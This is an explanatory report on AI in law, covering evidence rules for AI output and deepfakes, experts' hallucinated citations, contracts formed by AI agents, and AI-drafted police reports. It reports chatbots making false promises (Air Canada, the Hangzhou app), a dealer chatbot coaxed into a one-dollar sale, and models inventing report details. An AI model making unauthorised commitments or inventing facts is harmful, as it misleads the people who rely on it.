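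But the existing rules work only if someone objects and the judge sees the issue. Law360 also reports litigators' warnings that judges are accepting AI evidence at face value. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Published rulings are a poor guide to how often this happens, because most criminal defendants plead guilty and an unchallenged match produces no ruling. The Justice Department also has a stake in when AI output can be used as evidence, since its prosecutors would have to prove that their tools work.

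The complaint that the rule was too broad had more merit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) observed that the term "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. Most commenters agreed that the term was too broad, and the redraft largely fixes the problem. Its definition of AI still covers a weather forecast or a route planner, but the rule applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, which excludes most everyday software.

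Other critics feared that the rule would let in too much evidence, because a party could skip the expert, run a program and argue that its output met the new standard. The committee replied in its note that the standards would ordinarily be impossible to meet without an expert. Some commenters wanted standards written specially for machines instead of borrowed from Rule 702. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, who drafts its proposals, objected that when an expert relied on a machine's analysis, the same analysis would have to meet two different tests. His objection is a good reason to keep Rule 702's four requirements, and the note can still explain what they mean for software.

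On May 7, 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts at its autumn meeting rather than publish the redraft. In June the committee above it also declined to act. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version would take more than three years to come into effect. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged members to ask first whether the drafts were necessary.

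The October 15 meeting in Boston did not revive the project. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The article attributed this to the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Judges therefore still have to apply rules written for people and simpler machines to AI output.

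### When nobody admits that AI made it

Rule 707 would cover output that a party openly presents as the work of AI. If the dispute is over whether a recording or document is genuine, the party offering it needs only enough evidence under Rule 901 for a reasonable jury to find that it is. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video is usually enough.

The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) that would raise that standard through a two-step test. The challenger would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text as well as sound and pictures, so it would apply to an AI-forged medical report or letter.

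Of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, only 15 had seen someone challenge evidence as a deepfake. The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which prosecutors obtained an indictment using audiovisual material that an informant had fabricated. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. Nobody has established that he used AI.

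A Justice Department lawyer asked the committee how anyone could make the initial showing if good fakes are undetectable. The possible signs on Capra's list, which Brinsa summarises, are mostly facts about the file's history, such as missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, or a copy offered without the original. At the Boston meeting, OpenAI's Shira Anderson said she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in future. If she is right, disputes will depend on provenance, and people who keep their original files will be in a much better position than those who keep only screenshots.

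### Experts and witnesses who draft with AI

An expert can also use a language model just to write up his own opinion. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, the state relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. He had drafted it with GPT-4o, and it cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had put "[cite]" in his notes as a reminder to add references, and that the model had apparently filled in the references itself.

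In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded a deepfake expert's declaration that contained false, AI-generated references, and refused to let him file a corrected one. She did not doubt his expertise, and he stood by his opinions. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury without checking the text, and she concluded that this had destroyed his credibility with the court. The ruling was severe, since his knowledge of deepfakes did not depend on the false references. It is still defensible, because judges cannot test most of an expert's claims themselves and rely on experts to check what they sign.

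Van Keulen was more lenient in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic. An Anthropic data scientist had filed a declaration on how large the sample of chats needed to be. One of its citations gave the wrong title and authors for a real article, because a lawyer had used Claude to format it. Van Keulen struck the paragraph containing that citation and kept the rest of the declaration.

An expert's prompts can do more damage than a bad citation. In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, the plaintiffs said that an expert for the manufacturer 3M had used ChatGPT to create more than 80 percent of his report. According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, one of his prompts was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding." An expert is supposed to draw conclusions from the evidence, but this prompt starts with the conclusion. Schwartz also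 told ChatGPT to argue his side in *Mata*, but he was an advocate, while the 3M expert had a duty to be objective. Without the prompt, jurors would have had little sign that the report began from a conclusion.

Courts want witnesses of fact to say what they remember, not to produce a well-written account. English rules say that a witness statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, opened a consultation on AI in court documents. It proposed that lawyers declare that AI was not used to generate the content of trial witness statements, including by altering, strengthening or rephrasing the evidence. Experts would have to identify and explain any use of AI beyond administrative tasks such as transcription. The council saw no need for a general duty to disclose AI use in lawyers'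 written arguments, because a named lawyer already takes responsibility for them.

The distinction is sensible because a judge can check a legal argument against the authorities, but nobody can check a rephrased memory against the original. A model asked to make a statement clearer may turn "I think he was angry" into "he was visibly angry", and a witness who signs the new version may come to remember it that way. Solicitors have long reworded witnesses' statements in the same way, and English judges have complained about it for years. The declaration would be hard to enforce, though, because a witness can run a draft through a chatbot at home before her solicitor sees it. Solicitors could reduce the risk by interviewing witnesses themselves and keeping the recording or notes, which the court could compare with the signed statement.

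## Who is bound by a contract that a machine wrote?

Unlike a witness statement, a contract does not have to be in anyone's own words. Judges generally treat a signature, a click or a reply as agreement if a reasonable person would see it that way, whatever the signer privately understood.

In a 1934 English case, Harriet L'Estrange had bought a cigarette vending machine for her café and signed an order form without reading the small print, which excluded any warranty that the machine would work. The machine did not work, but the court held her to the form because she had signed it. The result would have been the same if the seller had used a language model to write the small print.

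Suppose two companies agree by e-mail on a one-year supply deal, and one asks a model to write the contract. The model adds an automatic renewal clause, because such contracts often have one, and both directors sign without noticing it. The companies are probably bound for a second year, because signing a contract can make a clause binding even if a model invented it. A court can correct a document that fails to record what the parties had agreed, but it requires strong proof of that earlier agreement. An e-mail stating "one year only, no renewal" might be enough. If the companies never discussed renewal, the court has no earlier agreement on it to restore.

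The main limit on enforcing online terms is that the user must have had fair notice of them. In July 2026 a California appeals court enforced an arbitration clause in the terms of an app from Cruise, a driverless-taxi company. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* warns organisations that such terms may bind them even if their representative never reads them. By contrast, Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) describes a case in which a divided Eleventh Circuit panel ruled that a consumer was not bound by terms because the link to them was too hard to notice. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, a Pennsylvania judge held some users to an arbitration clause they had accepted on a clear screen, but not a user who had seen only an earlier version without the same notice.

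### Contracts made with no person present

Companies let computers order goods from each other decades before language models existed, and legislators dealt with the question early. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 text that 49 American states have adopted, covers it in section 14. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent by doing something she knows, or has reason to know, will cause it to complete the deal.

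Section 14 settles only whether a contract can exist. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Automated transaction contracts*, the ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms, so a party can still argue fraud, mistake or unfairness.

The drafters of the 1999 act thought of an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, whose user is responsible for the results. They also wrote in their official comments that software might one day act autonomously, and left courts room to adapt the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents that shop for people probably fit the existing definition and can therefore commit their users to a purchase.

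UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) goes into more detail. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body for international trade law, and a model law is a text that countries can enact, with no force until they do. It covers systems that give the same output every time and systems that do not. Its main rules work in sequence:

- Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it.
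- Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. If they have not, the action belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose.
- An unexpected result is not enough by itself to escape article 7.
- Under article 8, which is optional, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

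If a purchasing agent built on a language model orders 10,000 printers instead of 100, the order is the buyer's. A seller who reasonably took it for a real order can hold the buyer to it, even though nobody at the buyer's firm wanted that many. But if the buyer has ten employees and has always ordered two printers a year, the seller should probably have asked whether it was a mistake. Article 8 puts the loss on whichever side was better placed to notice the error. That seems fair, and it's a pity that UNCITRAL made the article optional.

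The company that built the model is usually not a party to the contract. The buyer in this example owes the seller, and then has to seek compensation under its own agreement with the AI company. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, is working on contract terms that parties could adopt to settle these risks in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) presents a working draft that the institute has not approved. The institute adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. The Commonwealth produced a model law on digital trade the same year. It is meant to help Commonwealth members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

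### When two programs trade by mistake

The best-known judgment on mistakes in contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software. In April 2017 a fault cut Quoine's own pricing program off from outside market data, and the list of open orders nearly emptied. B2C2's software then offered ether at its fallback price of ten bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's platform was automatically closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, and it accepted that price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin.

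Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its own terms made completed orders irreversible. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can cancel a contract if one side was seriously mistaken and the other knew it. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five appeal judges upheld the ruling against the exchange.

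The doctrine of unilateral mistake depends on what the other side knew, but nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades went through, so the court considered what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew. The doctrine would apply if he had known or should have known that only a mistaken party would accept his program's price, and had acted to take advantage of the mistake. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the software. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the appeal judges also counted what he learned up to the moment of the trade, so an operator who learns that the other side is mistaken cannot simply leave the program running. Boonen had neither planned to exploit an error nor known of one. According to Asia Law Network, the majority also thought the other traders were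 mistaken about how the platform worked, not about the terms of the trades.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought a court could set the contract aside if a reasonable person would have found the mistake obvious, according to Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic Contracts*. Anyone who saw a sale at 250 times the market price would have known something had gone wrong.

The majority's test suits a program like B2C2's, because a programmer who writes "if there is no data, quote ten" has chosen the price. It works badly for a language model that negotiates on its own, because the developer has never heard of the deal and the user may have typed only "get the best price you can". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should then count. If nobody's does, the mistaken side always loses, and a firm benefits from not watching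 its agent. Mance's test avoids this because it does not require actual knowledge, and article 8 of the Model Law similarly covers what a party should have known.

In December 2023 a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a new Tahoe for one dollar. He was joking and did not sue. If he had, he would probably have lost under Mance's test, article 8 and the ordinary rule about outward assent, because no reasonable person would have thought the dealer meant it.

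### When a customer believes the chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within days, but Air Canada refused.

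In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was "just a part of" the airline's website. It also said that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

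The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, not a contract on the chatbot's terms, though people often describe the case as one about a company bound by its chatbot's promise. Negligent misrepresentation is a civil wrong that requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The tribunal set the loss at $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Moffatt would have received roughly the same amount if the promise had been binding, so the choice of legal theory made little difference to the award.

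A customer who reads a chatbot's false promise only after buying a ticket did not rely on it when buying, so a misrepresentation claim fails. Air Canada also argued that its conditions of carriage protected it, but it never filed the relevant part, so the tribunal could not consider whether a well-written disclaimer would have worked.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in a case with weaker facts. In June 2025 a man asked an AI app about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When he proved it wrong, the app promised him compensation and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the app promised 100,000 yuan ($14,400) and that he sued for nearly 10,000. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. It held that an AI has no legal personality and cannot make a binding declaration,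 and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on its behalf. The court also found that the man had suffered no harm, because the false answer had not affected any later decision. Ivy Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, a commentary for the law firm Gowling WLG, adds that under this reasoning an AI cannot be a company's agent or representative.

The two decisions can be reconciled. Air Canada put its chatbot on its site to tell customers about fares, and the disputed statement was about a fare. The Chinese developer offered a general question-answering service and had never invited anyone to negotiate damages with it. But the Hangzhou court's broad statement that an AI cannot make binding declarations cannot be right for every case, because then no automated shop could sell anything. A company that authorizes its software to sell at a price should be bound by the sale, as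 the law in most places already provides.

### Agents that click "I agree"

With shopping agents, the customer is the one using the machine. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued the maker of an AI browser assistant that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts and bought things at their request. A trial judge banned the assistant in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on August 4, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon had relied on anti-hacking laws, which apply to whoever "accesses" a computer without permission. The judges held that it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

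The judges relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers. The ruling also leaves open claims for breach of Amazon's terms of service. In a brief supporting a rehearing, a software industry group complained of "profound uncertainty" about when the operator of an agent is responsible for what it does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

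If the user is the one who visits the shop, then presumably the user also accepts its terms. *Artificial acceptance*, by the English law firm Cripps, takes this view. It argues that an AI is an instrument rather than a legal agent, because it has no legal identity, and that someone who uses it for tasks that involve accepting terms accepts the risk. This matches the Model Law and the 1999 act.

Fair notice is the harder question. Courts decide whether a link was noticeable by imagining a person in front of a screen, but an agent's user may have given one instruction days earlier and never seen the screen. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* asks whether the user assents when she sets up the agent or when the agent clicks. If the set-up counts, she agreed to terms she had no chance to see. If the click counts, the shop can argue that the agent processed the whole page, including a pale grey link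 that a person would have missed. Terms would then bind shoppers who use agents more readily than those who don't, which is hard to justify. A court could avoid the problem by holding the user to the price and the ordinary terms of a purchase, and requiring separate notice to a person for anything unusual, such as giving up the right to sue.

### What did the parties mean?

To decide what a contract requires, judges ask what the parties meant, or what a reasonable person in their position would have understood. They look at the words of the clause, the rest of the document, the purpose of the deal and, where the rules allow it, the negotiations. This assumes that somebody had the clause in mind. If a model wrote it and neither side read it, it may be just a plausible sentence of a type common in similar contracts, with no intention behind it for judges to find.

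Lawyers have also used clauses whose effect was unclear without any help from AI. Bonds that governments sell to foreign investors have long included a promise that the debt will rank *pari passu*, Latin for "on equal footing", with the government's other debts. The meaning is clear for a company, because a bankruptcy court divides what is left among creditors according to rank. A country cannot go into bankruptcy, so it was never obvious what the promise added, but lawyers kept copying the clause from one bond to the next.

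In 2000 an investment fund, Elliott Associates, persuaded a court in Brussels that the clause barred Peru from paying the creditors who had accepted a debt restructuring unless it also paid Elliott, which had refused. Peru settled. In *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013), the law professors Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott describe asking the lawyers who drafted such bonds what the clause meant. The lawyers gave conflicting explanations, and most firms had left the wording unchanged for years after the Brussels decision. In 2012 the federal appeals court in New York adopted a similar reading against Argentina, partly because of the particular wording of its bonds and its conduct towards creditors who had refused its restructuring. Argentina could not pay the bondholders who had accepted without also paying the others in full, and it defaulted in July 2014. A trade association then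 published a new standard clause that ruled out this interpretation.

Copying a clause by hand and generating one with a model fail in the same way, because both favour common wording over wording that someone has thought about. But anyone could trace the bond lawyers' clause back through earlier deals. A model's clause resembles thousands of earlier ones without coming from any particular one, so there is often no history to consult. The parties' chats with the model may be the best remaining evidence of what either of them wanted, if a court lets the other side see them.

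When other methods fail, courts can read an ambiguous clause against the party who drafted it, a rule that lawyers call *contra proferentem*. One reason for the rule is that the drafter could have been clearer. Another is that the drafter is often the stronger side, as an insurer is. The usual American version applies to whoever supplied the words, so it can still apply when both sides used the same model. A company that gives a customer text written by a model has supplied the words, even if the customer had the same model explain them to her, because the company chose to offer the text and could have changed it.

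The rule that ambiguous wording is read against its drafter breaks down when two companies' agents trade revisions until both accept. Courts already hesitate to apply it between businesses that negotiated on equal terms, and it would be arbitrary to penalise the company whose agent produced the final wording. A judge would have to rely on the purpose of the deal, trade custom, or a reasonable term to fill the gap. In extreme cases, there is no contract. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), the parties had agreed on cotton arriving from Bombay on the ship *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, each side meant a different one, and the buyer did not have to pay.

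Using the same model on both sides also makes ambiguity harder to spot before anyone signs. Demir found that a second model is useful for checking holdings because different models make different mistakes. Two companies that ask the same model whether a clause is clear are likely to get the same answer, and each may take the other's lack of objection as confirmation.

### Asking a model what the words mean

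Some judges and scholars have proposed using language models for interpretation as well. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaper had installed an in-ground trampoline, a child was hurt on it, and his insurer refused to defend him. One question was whether the work counted as "landscaping" under the policy. The Eleventh Circuit instead decided the case based on a statement in his insurance application. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote separately that he had asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and both had answered that installing the trampoline could be landscaping.

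Newsom argued that judges look for the ordinary meaning of words, and that models learn from vast amounts of ordinary writing. Dictionaries offer several definitions and no way to choose between them, whereas a model can take the whole phrase into account, and anybody can use one cheaply. He proposed models as one aid among several, and acknowledged that they hallucinate and that litigants might try to manipulate them. Later that year, in the robbery case *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three models about the phrase "physically restrained", ten times each. The thirty answers varied in length and detail but largely agreed in substance, and he compared them to the answers thirty people might give.

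Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman make a fuller case, specific to contracts, in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). They argue that models can estimate what a term means in context, show how ambiguous it is, fill gaps, and measure how much outside evidence, such as an earlier letter, should change the reading. Courts now choose between a cheap method that ignores context and an expensive one that admits it, and a model could consider context at little cost. One of their examples is the litigation after Hurricane Katrina over whether "flood" in an insurance policy included water from a broken levee.

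The main objection is that the models' answers are unstable. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi found that models' judgments about legal meaning changed with the phrasing of the question, the choice of model and the method of turning the output into an answer. Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider reported in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025) that changing a question's format could change models' conclusions, which matched people's judgments only weakly. Newsom's thirty answers do not meet this objection, because asking one question ten times measures how much a model varies by chance, not how its answer changes when the insurer's lawyer rewords the question. A litigant can also try fifty wordings and show the judge only the one with the most favorable answer.

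A judge could partly fix this by having both sides agree on the questions beforehand, running many variations on several models and comparing all the answers. If the answers are nearly unanimous, that is some evidence of ordinary usage. If they change with the wording of the question, the term may be ambiguous. The method is still weaker for contracts than for statutes, because courts first want to know what these particular parties meant, and two cotton traders may use a word differently from the public. It is weakest for a clause that a model wrote. If a model rates its own typical wording as natural and clear, that adds little evidence that the signers understood it the same way.

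### How well models draft and review

Models have improved quickly at working with contracts, though the public tests are small and their newest results are at least a year old. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released CUAD, a set of 510 commercial contracts in which law students and lawyers had marked 41 kinds of clause. When the best model of the time was set to find 80 percent of the marked clauses, only 44 percent of the passages it flagged were correct.

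By 2024, language models could match junior staff on a narrow contract review task. In *Better Call GPT*, researchers at Onit, a legal software company, had junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and several models look for legal issues in ten procurement contracts, and scored them against senior lawyers' answers. The best models did about as well as the junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers, in minutes instead of hours and at a cost 99.97 percent lower. The sample was small and covered only one type of contract, and Onit sells contract software.

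Changing a contract is harder than finding a problem in it. In a February 2025 test by Vals AI, which evaluates models, lawyers scored about 80 percent on redlining (marking up proposed changes to a draft), and the best AI product scored 65 percent. AI tools did better at drafting from scratch. In September 2025 the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai compared 13 of them with practising lawyers on 30 drafting tasks, judging whether each first draft was reliable enough to use. On average, 56.7 percent of the lawyers' drafts passed. The best lawyer reached 70 percent, and the best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3 percent. On high-risk requests, products made for lawyers warned the user about the legal risk in 83 percent of their drafts and general chatbots did so in 55 percent, while the lawyers gave no such warnings.

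Newer models would probably score higher on all of these. But even the winning tool's drafts failed more than a quarter of the time, and the lawyers' drafts failed more often. A colleague or the other side's lawyer normally corrects a lawyer's first draft, but a landlord who gets a lease from a chatbot may have the tenant sign it the same afternoon. The tests also do not show how many errors survive into signed contracts, because a grader who is looking for errors scores each document separately.

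### Why so few disputes have come to light

Very few reported judgments depend on a clause written by a language model. Courts have ruled on what chatbots told customers and on whether AI agents may visit websites, but there is no database for contracts like Charlotin's for court filings. The scarcity of judgments is weak evidence that the contracts are sound.

At least two people with a reason to doubt a brief read it within weeks, but a contract may go unread after it is signed. Most clauses deal with events that usually don't happen, such as late delivery, insolvency or a sale of the business, so a bad clause does no harm until such an event occurs. Argentina issued bonds with its disputed wording from 1994 and lost in court over it in 2012. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the oldest contracts drafted with it are only four years old.

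When a problem arises, firms that want to keep trading will often agree on a sensible fix. Others may settle or go to private arbitration, which usually leaves no public record. Even a published judgment may not mention AI. The signer is bound whoever wrote the words, so neither side has much reason to raise the drafting history unless the clause is ambiguous, and the side that used a model may prefer not to mention it.

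Such errors may also appear in many contracts at once. A badly drafted clause used to spread when one firm copied another's form, and lawyers in the same market at least knew which form it was. A popular model can put nearly the same wording into leases and service agreements for thousands of people who don't know each other. The first court to rule on that wording would then decide, in effect, what many other contracts mean, as the New York judges did for holders of bonds worded like Argentina's.

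## What happens when police reports are drafted by machine?

A police report can help put someone in jail the week it is written. Prosecutors use it to decide what to charge, and judges use it to decide whether to hold the suspect before trial. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, notes that it also plays a part in plea bargains, sentencing and motions to exclude evidence. He thinks the report matters most in misdemeanours and minor felonies, which get little further investigation. Most of those cases end in a plea, so no witness testifies and the report may remain the only official account.

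When a case goes to trial, the officer usually testifies from memory, months or years later, after rereading the report. The defence lawyer compares the report with the officer's testimony and with any video. The comparison is most useful if the officer wrote the report before watching the footage, because the two accounts are then independent. A mismatch may reveal a mistake or a lie, and a match corroborates the report. Many departments already let officers watch their footage first, which weakens this check. A program that writes the report from the recording weakens it further, because the report will agree with the audio whatever the officer remembers.

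### From the camera to the signature

The best-known tool is Draft One, which the body-camera company Axon released in April 2024. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), when an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft report.

The transcript can be wrong before the software drafts a report from it. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested the speech recogniser Whisper on American body-camera footage and reports that it did well on routine traffic stops, but repeated phrases or missed key details in chaotic scenes, the ones lawyers are most likely to argue about. Software also has to work out who is speaking. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tried four AI systems on 27 British police recordings. The one that did best on most measures attributed 27.7 percent of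 utterances to the wrong speaker. They did not test Draft One, and most of their clips came from news coverage of serious incidents, so the rate on ordinary calls may be lower. But a single error can matter a great deal if the report attributes a passenger's admission to the driver.

Draft One works only from audio, so it misses anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned, as an Anchorage deputy chief pointed out after his department tried it. Axon's guide advises officers to describe aloud what they see and to repeat what people tell them, since the camera picks up the wearer's voice best. Draft One supports only English, so the guide also tells officers who can translate to do so aloud. This should produce fuller drafts, but it also puts more of the officer's version into the transcript. If an officer misunderstands a witness and repeats the misunderstanding, the program has both statements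 to draw on, and the officer's is recorded more clearly.

Next, the officer enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether she made an arrest, and picks a length, from about 200 words to 800. The program suggests details that the transcript seems to lack, and she can type or dictate answers. She can also skip the recording and have the model write from her own notes. Telling the model the charge before it writes may lead it to phrase an ambiguous exchange to fit the offence, much as ChatGPT invented the case law that Schwartz had asked for in *Mata*. Nobody seems to have measured this risk.

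The language model then writes a first-person narrative, leaving gaps marked "[INSERT]" where it lacks information. It can still invent details. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) gives the example of a generated witness statement that described a woman as of average height with brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. Background noise can also end up in the report. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* recounts how an AI-written report in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog because the film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the room.

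Finally, the officer edits the draft and signs it. She cannot submit it until she has filled in or deleted every "[INSERT]". Departments can also require a minimum amount of editing or have the software plant obvious errors for her to find. The planted errors test whether she has read the text, but not whether she has checked its accuracy, because someone skimming for obvious errors could miss a plausible one, such as the wrong hair color.

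The officer types her name under a statement that the report is, in the standard wording, "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". An officer who pastes the text into another records system can copy up to half the draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the program asks for this signature.

### What the officer remembers

Associated Press (2024) described an Oklahoma City sergeant, Matt Gilmore, who got a draft report in eight seconds after an hour-long search with his dog. He called it completely accurate and better than he could have written, and was impressed that it included another officer's remark that he did not remember hearing. The remark was on the recording, so including it made the report more complete, but the report no longer recorded only what Gilmore remembered. If he signs the standard statement, it will be untrue for that remark. By the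 time of a trial, he may not be able to tell whether he heard the remark or read it.

In RTI International's podcast interview *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), the criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams argues that people remember what they have written better than what they have reviewed. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Virginia, says he most fears that a defence lawyer will ask an officer about a sentence in a homicide report and the officer will reply that the AI wrote it and he only signed.

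Adams suggests that officers start with their own notes or a dictated account, let the model tidy it, and then edit every sentence. Axon partly adopted this approach in 2025, when it added the step for typed and dictated details. But Draft One shows its suggestions on the same screen, so the officer sees what the program has flagged as missing before she has given her own account. Axon logs that she provided something but does not store what she typed or dictated, which would be the best evidence of what she remembered before she read the draft.

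### Does it save time?

Axon launched Draft One with a quotation from an officer who said that colleagues using it spent 82 percent less time on reports. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) was the first controlled test of that claim. The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. Following a preregistered method, they measured the time between opening a report in the department's records system and submitting it for review, across 755 reports.

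A study of machine drafting found no significant difference in the time spent per report. The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes, but it means little because a few reports stayed open for many hours, and the standard error was 40 minutes. A more informative analysis reduces the influence of those outliers. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a saving of about 20 percent to an increase of about 20 percent, which rules out a saving close to 82 percent. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no effect.

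The study does not show that the model is slow at writing narratives, because the narrative may have been a small part of the job. Officers also have to enter details of every person and piece of property, and many already used templates for common incidents. The study also tested the 2024 version, and the current product has newer features. The result still matters to a police chief, since a department gains patrol time only if the whole report takes less time. About half of the officers who used the tool in Manchester believed it had saved them time, but the department decided not to buy it. Adams says the quote for Draft One alone came to about 11 percent of the department's budget after payroll.

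Other trials have been no more encouraging. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reports that the Anchorage police also found no time saving. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) studied a different tool at Hertfordshire Constabulary in England and, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, found that it added 18.5 minutes per incident. Axon still claims to cut writing time in half, as quoted in Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

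### Are the reports any better?

In Axon's own comparison, Draft One improved terminology and coherence and left completeness, neutrality and objectivity about the same. Adams et al. tested quality independently in a 2026 experiment, giving 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them drafted with AI, to 92 police supervisors who had spent an average of almost 22 years approving reports. The supervisors were not told which reports involved AI, and when asked to guess, they did no better than chance.

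Experienced readers rated the AI reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038), enough to move a typical report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile. Their ratings of overall quality did not differ reliably. The evidence for lower accuracy is suggestive but not strong, because the study compared six qualities. If those comparisons are independent, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one p-value would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to these readers, not how many errors it contained.

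More worryingly, supervisors approved about 22 percent of reports in both groups, even though they rated the AI reports less complete. The lower rating is expected because the tool has no visual input. Departments that count on sergeants to catch what officers miss are therefore relying on a check that did not work in this test.

Nobody has published an error rate for AI-drafted reports in real cases. A researcher would need to compare a large sample of first drafts with the footage and with the reports officers signed, and until recently departments did not have the first drafts.

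### The dispute over drafts

EFF (2025) found from police records and Axon's manuals that Draft One did not save its original draft or any later version. If an officer pasted the text into another company's records system, the draft disappeared when she closed the window. Departments could see from the logs that she had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not which words she had written.

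Some departments could not list their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because its reports included a searchable disclosure. Axon told one Colorado department about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

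Axon's product manager for generative AI said at a public discussion that the company did not store drafts "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. The third reason, given in the user guide, is to avoid leaving copies outside the department's own records system.

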